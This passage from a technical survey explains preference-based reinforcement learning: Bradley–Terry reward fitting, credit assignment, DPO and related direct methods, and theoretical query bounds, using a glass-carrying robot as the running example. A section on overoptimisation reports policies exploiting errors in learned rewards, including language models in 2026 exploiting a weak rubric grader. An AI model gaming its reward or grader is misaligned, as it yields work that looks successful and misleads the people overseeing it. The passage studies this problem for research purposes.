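Fürnkranz and colleagues learn a preference model for actions. Their algorithm is a form of policy iteration with comparisons in place of values:

1. Sample a set of states.
2. In each state, try every action, follow the current policy afterwards, and record several trajectories for each action.
3. Compare the trajectories of two actions at a time. If one action clearly wins, store that preference.
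4. For every pair of actions, train a classifier that predicts from the state which of the two is better.
5. In each state, let every classifier vote for an action. The new policy takes the action with the most votes, and the cycle starts again.

If the expert assigned the same numbers to outcomes as the designer, the glass robot would learn in the same order as in ordinary policy iteration. It would first learn to hurry once water has spilled, then to hurry from the start. The expert never has to imagine how a trip continues, because the trajectories show it.

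Comparing pairs also makes use of trajectories that a search for the single best action would waste. An older form of this algorithm stored a training example only when one action was significantly better than all the others. Fürnkranz and colleagues tested both versions on two control problems with between 3 and 17 actions. In balancing a pole on a cart with nine actions, the older version could learn from 27% of the sampled states and the new one from 78%. With more actions, the older version found fewer successful policies, while the new one's success rate hardly changed. The preferences came from numeric returns, so the test shows that pairs use trajectories efficiently, but not that people could supply the preferences.

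The main obstacle is the number of comparisons required. In the chemotherapy simulation, a single pass covers 1,000 patients, with six pairs of doses per patient and ten pairs of trajectories per pair of doses, for a total of 60,000 comparisons. A doctor who spent one minute on each would need 1,000 hours. The algorithm can also compare just two randomly chosen actions in each state. In a test with five actions, this worked about as well for the same number of preferences, but it took more simulator steps because one trajectory from each of five actions provides ten comparisons, while one from each of two actions provides only one.

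Theory suggests that the number of queries rises quickly on larger problems. Abdelkareem and colleagues describe a guarantee for a related algorithm, which also compares actions by showing the trajectories that follow them. The number of queries it requires grows with the square of the number of states and with 1/ε², where ε is how far the final policy may fall short of the best one. Halving ε therefore takes four times as many queries. The method of Fürnkranz and colleagues also requires an environment that can restart in any sampled state, which is easy with a simulated patient and impossible with a real one.

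### Fitting a reward to the answers

A learned reward makes each of the expert's answers more useful because it can score any trajectory, including those the expert never saw. The agent can therefore train for millions of steps between queries, and old answers stay useful when the policy changes. The algorithm alternates between fitting the reward and running standard reinforcement learning on it, as in the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues. In *Model-Free Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann removed the need for a known or estimated model of the environment, which earlier preference-based methods for continuous control had required.

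Most recent methods fit the reward with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If U(τ) is the score of trajectory τ, the model predicts that the expert prefers τ₁ to τ₂ with probability

$$\Pr(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{U(\tau_1)}}{e^{U(\tau_1)} + e^{U(\tau_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(U(\tau_1) - U(\tau_2))}}$$

Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 means a coin toss, and every extra point multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. The algorithm chooses the scores that make the expert's actual answers as probable as possible. To do this, it minimises the *cross-entropy loss*, which adds up one term for each answer:

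$$L = -\sum_{i} \ln \Pr(\text{winner}_i \succ \text{loser}_i)$$

Suppose the expert picks the careful trajectory A over the hurried trajectory B in 8 of 10 queries, and B over trajectory C, which drops the glass, in 9 of 10. If p is the predicted probability that A beats B, the first ten answers contribute −8 ln p − 2 ln(1 − p) to the loss. This term is smallest at p = 0.8, where the odds are 4 to 1 and the score gap is the log of the odds, ln 4 = 1.39. Likewise, the gap between B and C is ln 9 = 2.20. If C has a score of 0, B has 2.20 and A has 3.58.

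The model can now predict the result for A and C, a pair the expert has never compared. The odds of A beating C are 4 × 9 = 36 to 1, a probability of 36/37, or 97.3%. This prediction relies on the model's assumption that each trajectory has a single score. If the expert then picked A over C in only 9 of 10 queries, no scores could match all three results, and the fitted scores would only approximate them.

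A perfectly consistent expert causes a different problem. If A won all ten queries against B, widening the gap between their scores would always reduce the loss, so the best gap would be infinite. Developers can prevent this with a penalty on large scores. Some older methods instead used a *hinge loss*, which Wirth and colleagues write as max(0, 1 − gap). This loss is zero once the winner leads by at least one point. Careless answers need a separate remedy. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, so that one slip would not pull together the scores of two clearly different clips.

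### Dividing one answer among many steps

An answer about A and B covers 14 steps, but reinforcement learning usually needs a reward for each step. Working out which steps deserve the credit or the blame is called *credit assignment*. The usual approach is to define the score of a trajectory or segment as the sum of its step scores,

$$U(\tau) = \sum_t \hat r(s_t, a_t)$$

and to fit the step scores r̂ through the Bradley–Terry formula. The expert's answers then say something about the sums, but nothing directly about the individual steps.

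In trajectory A, the robot takes ten careful steps. In B, it takes one quick step that spills water and three more that spill nothing. The following step scores differ a great deal, but each row gives A the required lead of 1.39:

| Careful step | Quick step that spills | Later quick step | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.39 | 0 | Avoid spilling |
| 0.139 | 0 | 0 | Take as many careful steps as possible |
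| 0 | 0 | −0.46 | Avoid quick steps even after the spill |

The expert probably meant the scores in the top row. With the scores in the middle row, the robot scores higher by pacing around the room than by arriving. The scores in the bottom row penalise the only quick steps that did no harm.

A different query can settle this, though more answers about A and B cannot. Suppose the robot spills some water immediately on two trips, then finishes one trip quickly and the other carefully. Both mistaken versions predict the expert will prefer the careful finish. If the expert picks the quick one, the algorithm has to revise the scores. Shorter clips also help because they contain fewer steps that could explain the expert's choice.

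Summing step scores also assumes that the value the expert places on each step depends only on the current state and action. Wirth and colleagues warn that this assumption fails when the expert knows more about the situation than the state includes. It also fails when the expert cares about something other than a total. For example, the rule in the chemotherapy simulation compared the highest toxicity reached during each treatment. Monthly toxicity levels of 1, 1, 1 and of 0, 0, 3 have the same total, but the rule would rank the first treatment higher if the tumours ended up the same size. A learned reward could approximate the rule by penalising high toxicity steeply, and could match this part of the rule exactly if the state included the highest level so far.

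Comparing clips of equal length leaves another ambiguity in the step scores, because adding the same constant to every score changes both sums by the same amount and leaves the predicted answers unchanged. But the constant can change what the robot does if trips can vary in length. A large positive constant rewards the robot for never arriving, while a large negative one rewards it for ending the trip as soon as possible, even by dropping the glass.

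A sum also ignores where a clip leads. Suppose the true reward is 1 for reaching the table and 0 for everything else. One clip shows the robot walking towards the table and another shows it walking away, but neither shows it arriving. Both sums are 0, so the model predicts a coin toss, although almost anyone would choose the clip with progress. Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026), in *RoDiF*, cite this problem as a reason to base preferences on the *advantage* of each action:

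$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

Here V\* is the best return the agent can expect from the state, and Q\* is the best it can expect after taking action a. In standard reinforcement learning, the advantage is 0 for the best action and negative for worse ones. With discounting, a step away from the table has a negative advantage because it delays arrival, even though its reward is 0.

If people judge progress but the algorithm treats their judgments as comparisons of summed rewards, the fitted reward function also includes some of the long-run value. This may help guide the agent, and could help explain why agents in the 2017 robotics experiments sometimes learned better from a learned reward than from the true one. But it can also mislead the agent if what counts as progress depends on a policy or environment that later changes.

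### When a policy exploits the learned reward

A learned reward is most reliable for behaviour similar to what the expert has compared. Reinforcement learning searches for the behaviour with the highest score, but a score can be high either because the behaviour is good or because the learned reward is too high. Suppose 1,000 possible trips are equally good, and the learned reward for each has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the trip with the highest score is overrated by about 3.2 points, and a more thorough search increases this error.

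Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They had a reward model with 6 billion parameters, in place of a human expert, compare pairs of answers from a language model. They then fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to its choices and optimised the language model's answers for the smaller models' scores. These scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then, with enough optimisation, fell.

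The simplest optimisation method in the study generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned score. For this method, the gain in the large model's score followed the curve

$$\text{gain}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where d measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original language model, a is the initial rate of improvement, and b reflects the damage from exploitation. The gain is largest at d = a/2b and has disappeared by twice that distance. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with b ln d in place of b d. Larger learned reward models and more comparisons generally led to better results before the decline.

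In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy didn't improve the large model's score at any given distance. It had much the same effect as stopping the training early.

The language models trained in 2026 against a weak rubric grader exploited its errors in the same way, although that grader was not a reward fitted to expert comparisons.

Fresh queries help because they target errors the policy has found. Suppose the robot learns to get a high score by pushing the glass along the floor with its foot. Its next trajectories will show this, the expert can reject them, and the refitted reward will give them a lower score. Comparisons collected before training can prevent the problem only if they happen to include a similar trip.

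In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used a controlled benchmark to study repeated rounds of retraining the reward model on new preferences and optimising the policy again. Exploitation of the reward model tended to decrease each round as the model became more accurate, but the performance gains also shrank. Restarting from the original policy in every round was reliable, though it limited how far the policy could develop. Other ways of starting a round often failed to undo exploitation that had begun early on, even though the reward model had been retrained.

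### Skipping the learned reward

The penalty for leaving the starting policy also led researchers back to direct policy search. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty makes it possible to train a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward. Their method, usually shortened to DPO, begins with the standard objective for training on a learned reward:

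$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[U(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and π_ref is the starting policy. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the price for moving. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{U(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

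The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its score. Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Rearranging the equation gives the score in terms of the policy:

$$U(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two scores. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the term with Z(x), which would be very hard to compute, cancels. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the gap is

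$$g = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

and the loss for this answer is ln(1 + e^(−g)). It no longer contains a separate reward, so the algorithm can adjust the policy directly.

In the example of the three trips with the glass, DPO gives the same policy as fitting scores first and then optimizing against them. Suppose the robot can reliably carry out whichever of A, B and C it chooses, and its starting policy picks each a third of the time. With β = 1, the fitted scores of 3.58, 2.20 and 0 weight the three probabilities by 36, 9 and 1, so the best policy produces A in 78% of trips, B in 20% and C in 2%. With β = 0.5, the penalty for moving away from the starting policy is smaller, and the proportions become 94%, 6% and 0.1%. DPO arrives at the same percentages from the expert's 20 answers without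 first calculating the scores.

DPO avoids two weaknesses of the older direct methods. Wilson and colleagues needed a distance between trajectories to judge whether a policy agreed with a human's preference, whereas DPO uses the probability that the policy gives to each recorded response. DPO can also calculate any policy's loss from existing comparisons, so it doesn't need new ones for every new candidate, as methods that compare policies with each other do.

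#### Contrastive preference learning

A robot's trajectory depends on chance as well as on its policy, because the same quick step may or may not spill water. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) adapted the idea to such tasks in *Contrastive Preference Learning*. They assume that the expert prefers the segment whose actions have the higher total advantage. They also use a form of reinforcement learning that gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions varied. If α is the weight of that bonus, the best policy satisfies

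$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \ln \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

The policy therefore rarely takes an action with a very negative advantage. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry model gives the gap between a preferred segment and a rejected one, leaving out discounting:

$$g = \alpha \sum_t \ln \pi(a^w_t \mid s^w_t) - \alpha \sum_t \ln \pi(a^l_t \mid s^l_t)$$

Training with the same loss makes the actions in preferred segments more likely relative to those in rejected segments. The algorithm does not need a learned reward or a value function, and the loss does not include the transition function. In principle, this model can also compare segments with different starting states, because it measures each action against the best the robot could have done from the state where it was taken. But the expert must then judge segments the same way, which requires some idea of what the robot could have done.

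Vatsa and colleagues apply DPO to *diffusion policies*, robot controllers that start with random noise and refine it into a movement over several steps. Their method treats the refining steps and the robot's movements as a single decision process, which makes the probability of each movement easier to calculate. For comparisons of whole trajectories, they assume that each action in the winning trajectory is probably better than the action at the same point in the losing one. This credit assignment is crude, because if B loses to A over the spill, training also discourages the three quick steps after it.

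#### When skipping the reward helps

Direct methods are simpler to run. DPO can train on a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. But its loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the compared answers. Suppose one policy produces A in 40% of trips and B in 10%, while another produces A in 4%, B in 1%, and something the expert has never seen in the remaining 95%. With the same starting policy, both have the same loss on the comparison between A and B.

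In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) investigated why training with a learned reward often works better for language models than a direct method. This is puzzling because a reward fitted to comparisons cannot contain more information about the expert than the comparisons do. The explanation with the most support was that judging an answer is often easier than writing one. A simple reward then takes relatively few comparisons to learn, and reinforcement learning only has to consider policies that do well under such a reward. A direct method has to search a much larger set of policies with the same data. The advantage disappeared when the task was to write two-word summaries, which are about as easy to write as to judge.

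A theoretical study from the same year, *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, found that neither approach is always better. If the true reward depends on only a few features, fitting it first can take far fewer comparisons. But if neither the reward model nor the policy can represent the right solution, a version of DPO that collects new comparisons during training can outperform both standard DPO and training on a learned reward.

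*RoDiF* (Vatsa et al.) reports evidence supporting a direct method, which outperformed existing methods on long robot manipulation tasks and still worked well when 30% of the answers were corrupted. The method treats each answer as ruling out the policies that disagree with it. Because a wrong answer can rule out the right policy, the loss largely ignores answers that conflict with the rest. The improvement may therefore come from this protection against errors as much as from skipping the reward. The robots had also learned from demonstrations beforehand, so the comparisons only had to adjust a working policy.

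If the glass robot starts with random movements, a learned reward has the advantage, because recognising a wet floor is much easier than controlling an arm. If the robot can already carry a glass and only has to choose between careful and hurried trips, a direct method could change that choice without a separate reward. The expert should still check new trips during training, because the loss would not show whether the robot had shifted to some third way of carrying the glass.

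## What comparisons can and cannot replace

All these methods assume that the expert's comparisons carry enough information to find good behaviour. Suppose an expert ranks the careful trip A first, the hurried trip B, which spills some water, second, and C, the trip with the dropped glass, last. The robot has two policies to choose from. The *steady* policy always produces B, while the *risky* policy produces A half the time and C the other half. Scores for the three trips would settle the choice, but the ranking alone does not:

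| Scores of A, B and C | Expected score, steady policy | Expected score, risky policy | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.6, 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Steady |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Risky |

Both sets of scores fit the ranking. Asking the expert to compare trips from the two policies doesn't help, because each policy wins half the time: the risky policy wins whenever it produces A and loses whenever it produces C. Wang and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that knowing every transition probability and the expert's answer to every query is not always enough to determine the best policy.

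The ranking leaves out *strength of preference*, which here means how much worse C is than B, compared with how much worse B is than A. A designer who assigns −5 to a spill and −50 to a dropped glass supplies this information, even if the numbers are poorly chosen.

The strength of a preference matters because chance affects which trip a policy produces. If each policy always produced the same trip, the robot would only have to find the top-ranked trip. When trips vary, a policy can win most comparisons and still have the lower expected return, as with the robot that drops every tenth glass. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) give another example in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*. A policy that earns a reward of 1 in a tenth of its trajectories and nothing in the rest loses 90% of its comparisons with one that always earns 0.01, even if the expert never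 makes a mistake.

### Comparing gambles

An expert can reveal strength of preference by choosing between gambles. A query might offer a choice between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. If A has a score of 1 and C a score of 0, the gamble has an expected score of p. An expert who is indifferent at p = 0.6 therefore gives B a score of 0.6. The algorithm can find this point by starting at p = 0.5 and halving the remaining range after each answer. Seven answers from a consistent expert narrow B's score to a range of less than 0.01.

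This works if the expert's choices satisfy four conditions, known as the *von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms* after the two authors who developed the theory in the 1940s:

- *Completeness*: for any two gambles, the expert prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: the expert's ranking of gambles is transitive, as in a total order of trips.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
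- *Independence*: if the expert prefers one gamble to another, mixing the same chance of some third outcome into both does not change the preference.

If an expert's preferences meet all four conditions, the expert ranks gambles by the expected value of some score. Only the score's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale, so we can set A's score to 1 and C's to 0 without changing the ranking.

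Real experts may violate any of these conditions. An expert who finds two trips incomparable violates completeness. An expert who refuses any risk of a dropped glass, however small, violates continuity. The same wish to rule out all risk led designers to infinite penalties. An expert who gives certainty special value may violate independence. For example, an expert might prefer a certain B to a gamble with an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of C. Now suppose the battery has a 90% chance of dying before the robot starts, whichever option the expert picks. Independence requires the expert to still choose B, but the expert may switch to the gamble because B is no longer certain.

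Gambles are also hard to show. A program could present ten trips, six like A and four like C, next to ten trips like B. But an expert can't realistically watch enough trips to judge a risk of one dropped glass in 500, and would have to reason about a stated probability instead. That removes much of the appeal of comparing visible behaviour.

### Strength from inconsistent answers

Most algorithms never have the expert compare gambles. They infer strength of preference from how often the expert's answers vary, assuming that an expert makes more mistakes when two trips are almost equally good. The Bradley–Terry scores fitted earlier were 3.58 for A, 2.20 for B and 0 for C. On a scale where C is 0 and A is 1, B is 0.61, so the steady policy scores higher than the risky one.

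That number depends on the assumed link between score gaps and mistakes. Wang and colleagues prove this with an expert who prefers A to B 70% of the time, B to C 80% of the time, and A to C 90.3% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model explains all three percentages with a score of 0.62 for B. So does another error model, in which the probability first rises in a straight line with the gap and then about half as steeply, but it gives B a score of 0.60. A gamble with a 61% chance of A and a 39% chance of C is therefore worse than B under the Bradley–Terry model and better than B under the other. (The paper prints the two chances the other way round, but with those numbers B would be better under both models.)

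The two models nearly agree, so few choices would depend on which one is right. But if the algorithm assumes only that larger gaps produce more reliable answers, it can infer much less from the three percentages. It can tell that the gap between B and C is larger than the gap between A and B, so B's score could be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. Comparing more trips would narrow the range, because each new trip adds gaps to compare.

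Reliable answers may also mean only that a difference is easy to see. An expert who can count steps will always prefer a dry trip of nine steps to one of ten, even if the extra step hardly matters. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these consistent answers would give a very large reward gap. A small splash near a laptop might matter much more, but if the expert sometimes misses it, the fitted gap would be small.

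An expert who always answers the same query the same way provides no information about how strong their preferences are. Any scores that put A above B and B above C fit the answers. The fitted gaps grow without limit unless a penalty limits them, and the scores then depend on the penalty and the choice of queries. If equally many queries compare A with B and B with C, B's score ends up halfway between those of A and C. If more queries compare A with B, that gap becomes larger, B's score falls below the midpoint, and the risky policy looks better even though the expert's preferences haven't changed.

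Some inconsistency in an expert's answers can help the agent learn. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) tested a learning algorithm with simulated experts. In one environment, the agent can easily find a small reward but has to explore to find a larger one. Most versions of the algorithm did best there with the second most consistent expert. The paper's explanation is that nearly perfect answers made it harder for the agent to abandon the small reward.

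### Rewards that fit the same answers

Even with the right error model, the answers depend only on gaps between scores, so many different rewards predict the same answers. Some differences between these rewards are harmless. For example, adding 100 points to every trajectory's score changes no gap and no choice between policies. Xu and colleagues argue that algorithms such as value iteration generally don't apply to comparisons because comparisons don't reveal such an offset. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring each trajectory's score relative to that of one fixed reference trajectory. The reference's own score stays unknown, but it is the same in every comparison.

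The unit of the scores may also be arbitrary. If an algorithm doubles every score and assumes that the expert is half as sensitive to gaps between scores, it predicts the same answers. Doubling doesn't change which policy has the highest expected score, but it matters if the algorithm weighs scores against something else, such as a penalty for leaving the starting policy. It then has the same effect as halving β, which raised the share of trip A from 78% to 94% in the earlier example.

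A constant added to every step, which comparisons of equally long clips can't detect, can do more damage. Adding 2 points per step turns B's one-point lead over A into an 11-point lead for A:

| Trajectory | Steps | Original return | Return with 2 extra points per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (slow and dry) | 10 | −10 | 10 |
| B (quick, with a spill) | 4 | −9 | −1 |

Any constant above one sixth of a point is enough to reverse the choice between A and B.

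Comparing complete trips can expose the constant because their lengths differ. If the expert's score were the original return, B would beat A slightly more often than not, whereas under the altered reward A would almost always win. The designer can also make the constant harmless by giving all trips the same length. If the robot waits at the table until 20 steps have passed, the extra points add 40 to both A and B. Many theoretical papers assume a fixed length. Novoseller and colleagues' algorithm also worked when comparing complete episodes of varying length, in a task where a car loses a point per step until it gets out of a valley.

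Even comparisons of complete trips can miss a difference between two reward functions if the expert sees only successful trips. For example, the corrected shaping reward from earlier adds 30 points to every trip that reaches the table, but only 6 to a trip that ends with a dropped glass after two tiles. This widens the gap between success and failure by 24 points, so the robot accepts less risk, although none of the expert's answers about successful trips support that change.

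### When no per-step reward fits

Comparisons can also express preferences that no reward for single steps can. Suppose the robot crosses a corridor and then a kitchen, and can walk carefully or quickly in each. The expert wants it to keep the same pace in both, because people nearby find sudden changes hard to predict. Careful walking in the kitchen would then have to earn more than quick walking if the robot walked carefully through the corridor, and less if it walked quickly. No reward for single steps can meet both requirements if the state in the kitchen doesn't record the earlier pace.

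The ranking is consistent, because a score of 1 for trips with an even pace and 0 for all others fits it perfectly. But a learned reward that sums step scores, when fitted to equally many answers about each of these preferences, gives both paces the same score in each room. It therefore doesn't reflect whether the pace is even, which is the only thing the expert cares about.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* studies this limit for three ways of defining a task:

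- a set of acceptable policies;
- a partial order of policies;
- a partial order of trajectories.

For each of them, the paper proves that some tasks have no matching per-step reward. One example has two states with two actions each, which gives four policies. Three are acceptable and should be equally good, and the fourth should be worse. In the glass example, the designer might accept any trip except one that is quick in both rooms. The three accepted trips have equal returns only if careful and quick movement give the same reward in each room. The trip that is quick in both rooms then has the same return as the others.

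That example is easy to fix, because the acceptable policies don't have to be equally good. A small penalty for each quick walk puts all three above the fourth, though it also ranks the fully careful trip highest. The even-pace task needs a different fix. If the state records how the robot crossed the corridor, a reward can favor keeping the same pace in the kitchen. But the number of possible histories grows quickly with the length of the trip, so a state that records the full history soon becomes too large to learn from. The paper also provides efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward for a given task and environment, or report that none exists.

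Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) approach the same limit from the side of the expert's preferences. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, they extend the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to sequences of decisions and add that preferences must be *memoryless*. This means that the expert's ranking of what could happen next doesn't depend on what happened before. The score of a trajectory then has the form

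$$U = r_0 + m_0\left(r_1 + m_1\left(r_2 + \dots\right)\right)$$

Each step has a reward r and a multiplier m, which determines how much the rest of the trajectory counts. If the multiplier is always γ, this is the usual discounted return. A multiplier of 0 after a dropped glass would make everything that follows irrelevant. A plain sum of rewards requires the expert's preferences to satisfy a stronger condition. The preferences of the expert who wants an even pace aren't memoryless, because the better pace in the kitchen depends on the pace in the corridor.

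In 2023, Bowling and colleagues also gave exact conditions for per-step rewards, with a discount factor that can vary between transitions. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines three kinds of task that are often difficult to express: tasks with several objectives, tasks where risk matters in its own right, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

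Comparing trajectories doesn't remove all of these limits. Suppose the expert wants the robot to be able to put the glass down safely at any moment. A recording shows what the robot did, but it may not show whether the robot could have stopped safely halfway. An expert who judges a policy by its worst possible trip also needs to know what other trips the policy might produce. Both experts would have to compare policies, or at least learn more about them than a single trip can show.

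### The price of comparisons in theory

If a hidden reward exists, theorists can calculate how much harder it is to learn from comparisons than from rewards. They usually measure difficulty by sample complexity or regret. *Sample complexity* is the number of steps, episodes or queries that an algorithm needs to find a policy within ε of the best one. *Regret* is the total return that the agent loses while it learns, compared with following the best policy from the start. If regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

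The calculations need an assumption about how the expert's answers reflect the hidden reward. Novoseller and colleagues assume that the probability of preferring a trip rises linearly with its lead in total reward. Comparisons then favour the policy with the higher expected return. Suppose the probability is one half plus half the lead. If B's score is 0.6, A beats B 70% of the time and C beats B 20% of the time, so the risky policy wins 45% of its comparisons with the steady one. If B's score is 0.4, the risky policy wins 55%. The expert makes fewer mistakes when the lead is larger, so the frequency of mistakes shows how strong each preference is, which the ranking did not.

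Their algorithm keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards and another over the dynamics of the environment. In each round, it samples two pairs of rewards and dynamics, computes the best policy for each pair, and runs both policies. The expert compares the two trajectories, and the algorithm updates its distributions. The proven regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states and to the square root of the number of steps, so quadrupling the steps doubles the bound. In simulations, the algorithm was competitive with a similar one that received the numeric reward after every step.

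This guarantee holds only in the long run, once the agent has learned how the environment behaves. Xu and colleagues warn that the time needed to learn this could grow exponentially with the length of a trajectory. They proved the first general guarantees for a limited amount of training, using a weaker assumption about the expert. They assume that if one policy has a higher expected return than another, its trajectories win more than half of their comparisons, by a margin at least proportional to the difference in return.

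Their method works backwards from the last step. In each state, it tries two actions, follows the best policy found so far for the remaining steps, and asks the expert to compare the results. To get to a state in the first place, the agent trains on an artificial reward of 1 for reaching it. For a problem with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, with total rewards between 0 and 1, the number of comparisons grows as

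$$\frac{H^2 S A}{\varepsilon^2}$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. This matches the number of episodes in the best guarantee for numeric rewards that Xu and colleagues cite. They also show that no method can manage with fewer than about SA/ε² comparisons in the worst case. With 20 states, two actions, ten steps and ε = 0.1, the two formulas give 400,000 and 4,000. At five seconds per answer, 400,000 comparisons would take more than 550 hours.

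By contrast, simulated robots with far larger state spaces learned from 700 human answers in the 2017 experiments. The theory has to cover the hardest problem of a given size, and the method learns about each state separately. A neural network can apply what it learns in one state to similar ones, but it has no comparable guarantee.

The guarantee that Abdelkareem and colleagues describe applies to another version of this method, in which the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of states. That version uses more comparisons to reduce the number of steps when ε is small.

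#### Turning comparisons back into rewards

Wang and colleagues take a different route and connect the expert to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm:

1. The agent runs a random policy once and keeps the result as a reference trajectory.
2. The program keeps a set of all rewards that are still plausible.
3. When the learning algorithm needs a reward for a new trajectory, the program checks whether the plausible rewards nearly agree on its lead over the reference.
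4. If they agree, the program returns that lead without a query.
5. If they disagree, the expert compares the new trajectory with the reference many times. The program converts the share of wins into a lead, returns it, and discards rewards that fit the results badly.

An agent that learns from comparisons needs no more experience than one that receives numeric rewards, as long as its learning algorithm tolerates small errors in the rewards. The number of queries depends on how complicated the reward is and how accurate the answers must be, not on how long the agent trains. Wang and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences may not be more difficult than standard reinforcement learning.

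This conclusion depends on strong assumptions. The program has to know the error model, and the expert's error rate must keep changing noticeably with the lead, even for very uneven pairs. The number of queries in the guarantee grows with 1/α², where α is the smallest slope of the curve that links leads to probabilities. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an expert picks the worse trajectory about once in 22,000 comparisons when the lead is 10 points and once in 60,000 when it is 11, so telling these leads apart takes an enormous number of answers. If leads can reach 10 points, 1/α² is about 30 million times what it would be if the curve stayed as steep as it is for an even pair. Wang and colleagues suspect that a better analysis could avoid much of this increase.

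The repeated queries in step 5 also require fresh answers. A person who has already compared two trips will probably remember the result and repeat it, so 100 answers may contain little more information than one. The program could ask 100 different people instead, but their answers may vary because they really disagree about what is good.

#### Delayed feedback, large problems and old data

Part of the difficulty of learning from comparisons comes from receiving feedback only at the end of an episode. An agent that receives one numeric score at that point also has to work out which steps deserve credit. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) develops an algorithm for this kind of feedback and adapts it to comparisons, with the same sample complexity guarantee under a Bradley–Terry-type error model. So when feedback arrives only at the end, replacing the score with a comparison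 need not change how fast the required data grows, though the assumed error model may still add a large constant factor.

Other results extend the theory to problems with too many states to list. *Human-in-the-loop* (2022) allows very general models of the environment and of the expert's preferences. Its algorithm keeps every policy that could still be close to the best and runs the pair it can learn the most from. The paper bounds the regret and shows that the bound is close to the best possible in a simpler linear case. But Wang and colleagues point out that the computation is generally impractical, even for small problems.

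*Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* provides an algorithm that does not search through all policies and runs in time polynomial in the number of episodes. It assumes that the expert follows the Bradley–Terry model and that rewards and dynamics vary smoothly, so similar actions in similar states have similar results. Under these assumptions, regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, with a single answer per episode. The rate depends on the smoothness. If the paper's smoothness parameter equals the number of dimensions that describe a state and an action, the bound on average regret per episode falls with the sixth root of the number of episodes, so halving it takes 64 times as many episodes. For extremely smooth problems, halving it takes only about four times as many.

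These results all rely on a hidden reward, except those for the more general preferences in *Human-in-the-loop*. Without a hidden reward, the agent can still seek a von Neumann winner through the game played on two copies of the environment. Wang and colleagues simplify this game for preferences that depend only on how an episode ends, such as how tidy a robot leaves a kitchen. A separate learner plays each side, and the winner receives a reward of 1 and the loser 0. The number of comparisons grows as S²AH³/ε². Unlike the method with a reference trajectory, this one needs an answer for every pair of episodes.

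*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that starts with old comparisons and can then collect new ones. The paper measures only how far the final policy falls short of the best one, since poor behaviour during training may not matter. Its bound on this shortfall shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of new episodes, and is smaller if the old comparisons already lead to a good policy. The paper assumes that the rater follows the Bradley–Terry model but may answer inconsistently and may have an inaccurate idea of the true reward. An agent that knows how inconsistent and inaccurate the rater is can give the old answers the right weight, and in the paper's experiments it learned a better policy than an agent without that knowledge.

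## What the expert does and how far to trust the answers

Comparisons can replace a numeric reward only if the person making them can tell better behaviour from worse. That people can do this is the second premise of the argument for preferences, and studies of real people support it only in part. How much a person needs to know depends on their role in training.

### Five jobs for a person

A person could help train the glass robot by writing its reward, demonstrating how to carry a glass, scoring its trips, advising it while it learns from an existing reward, or judging which of two trips is better.

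| Job | What the person supplies | What the person must know | Can the agent outperform the person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward designer | A numeric function, before training | How numbers turn into behaviour | Yes, at whatever the numbers measure |
| Demonstrator | Recordings of the task | How to do the task well | Rarely, unless someone also ranks the recordings |
| Scorer | A grade for each trip | How good a trip is on a fixed scale | Yes |
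| Adviser | Hints on top of a reward | Something useful about the task | Yes, because the reward still measures success |
| Judge | A choice between two trips | Which of the two is better | Yes, as long as the judge can see the improvement |

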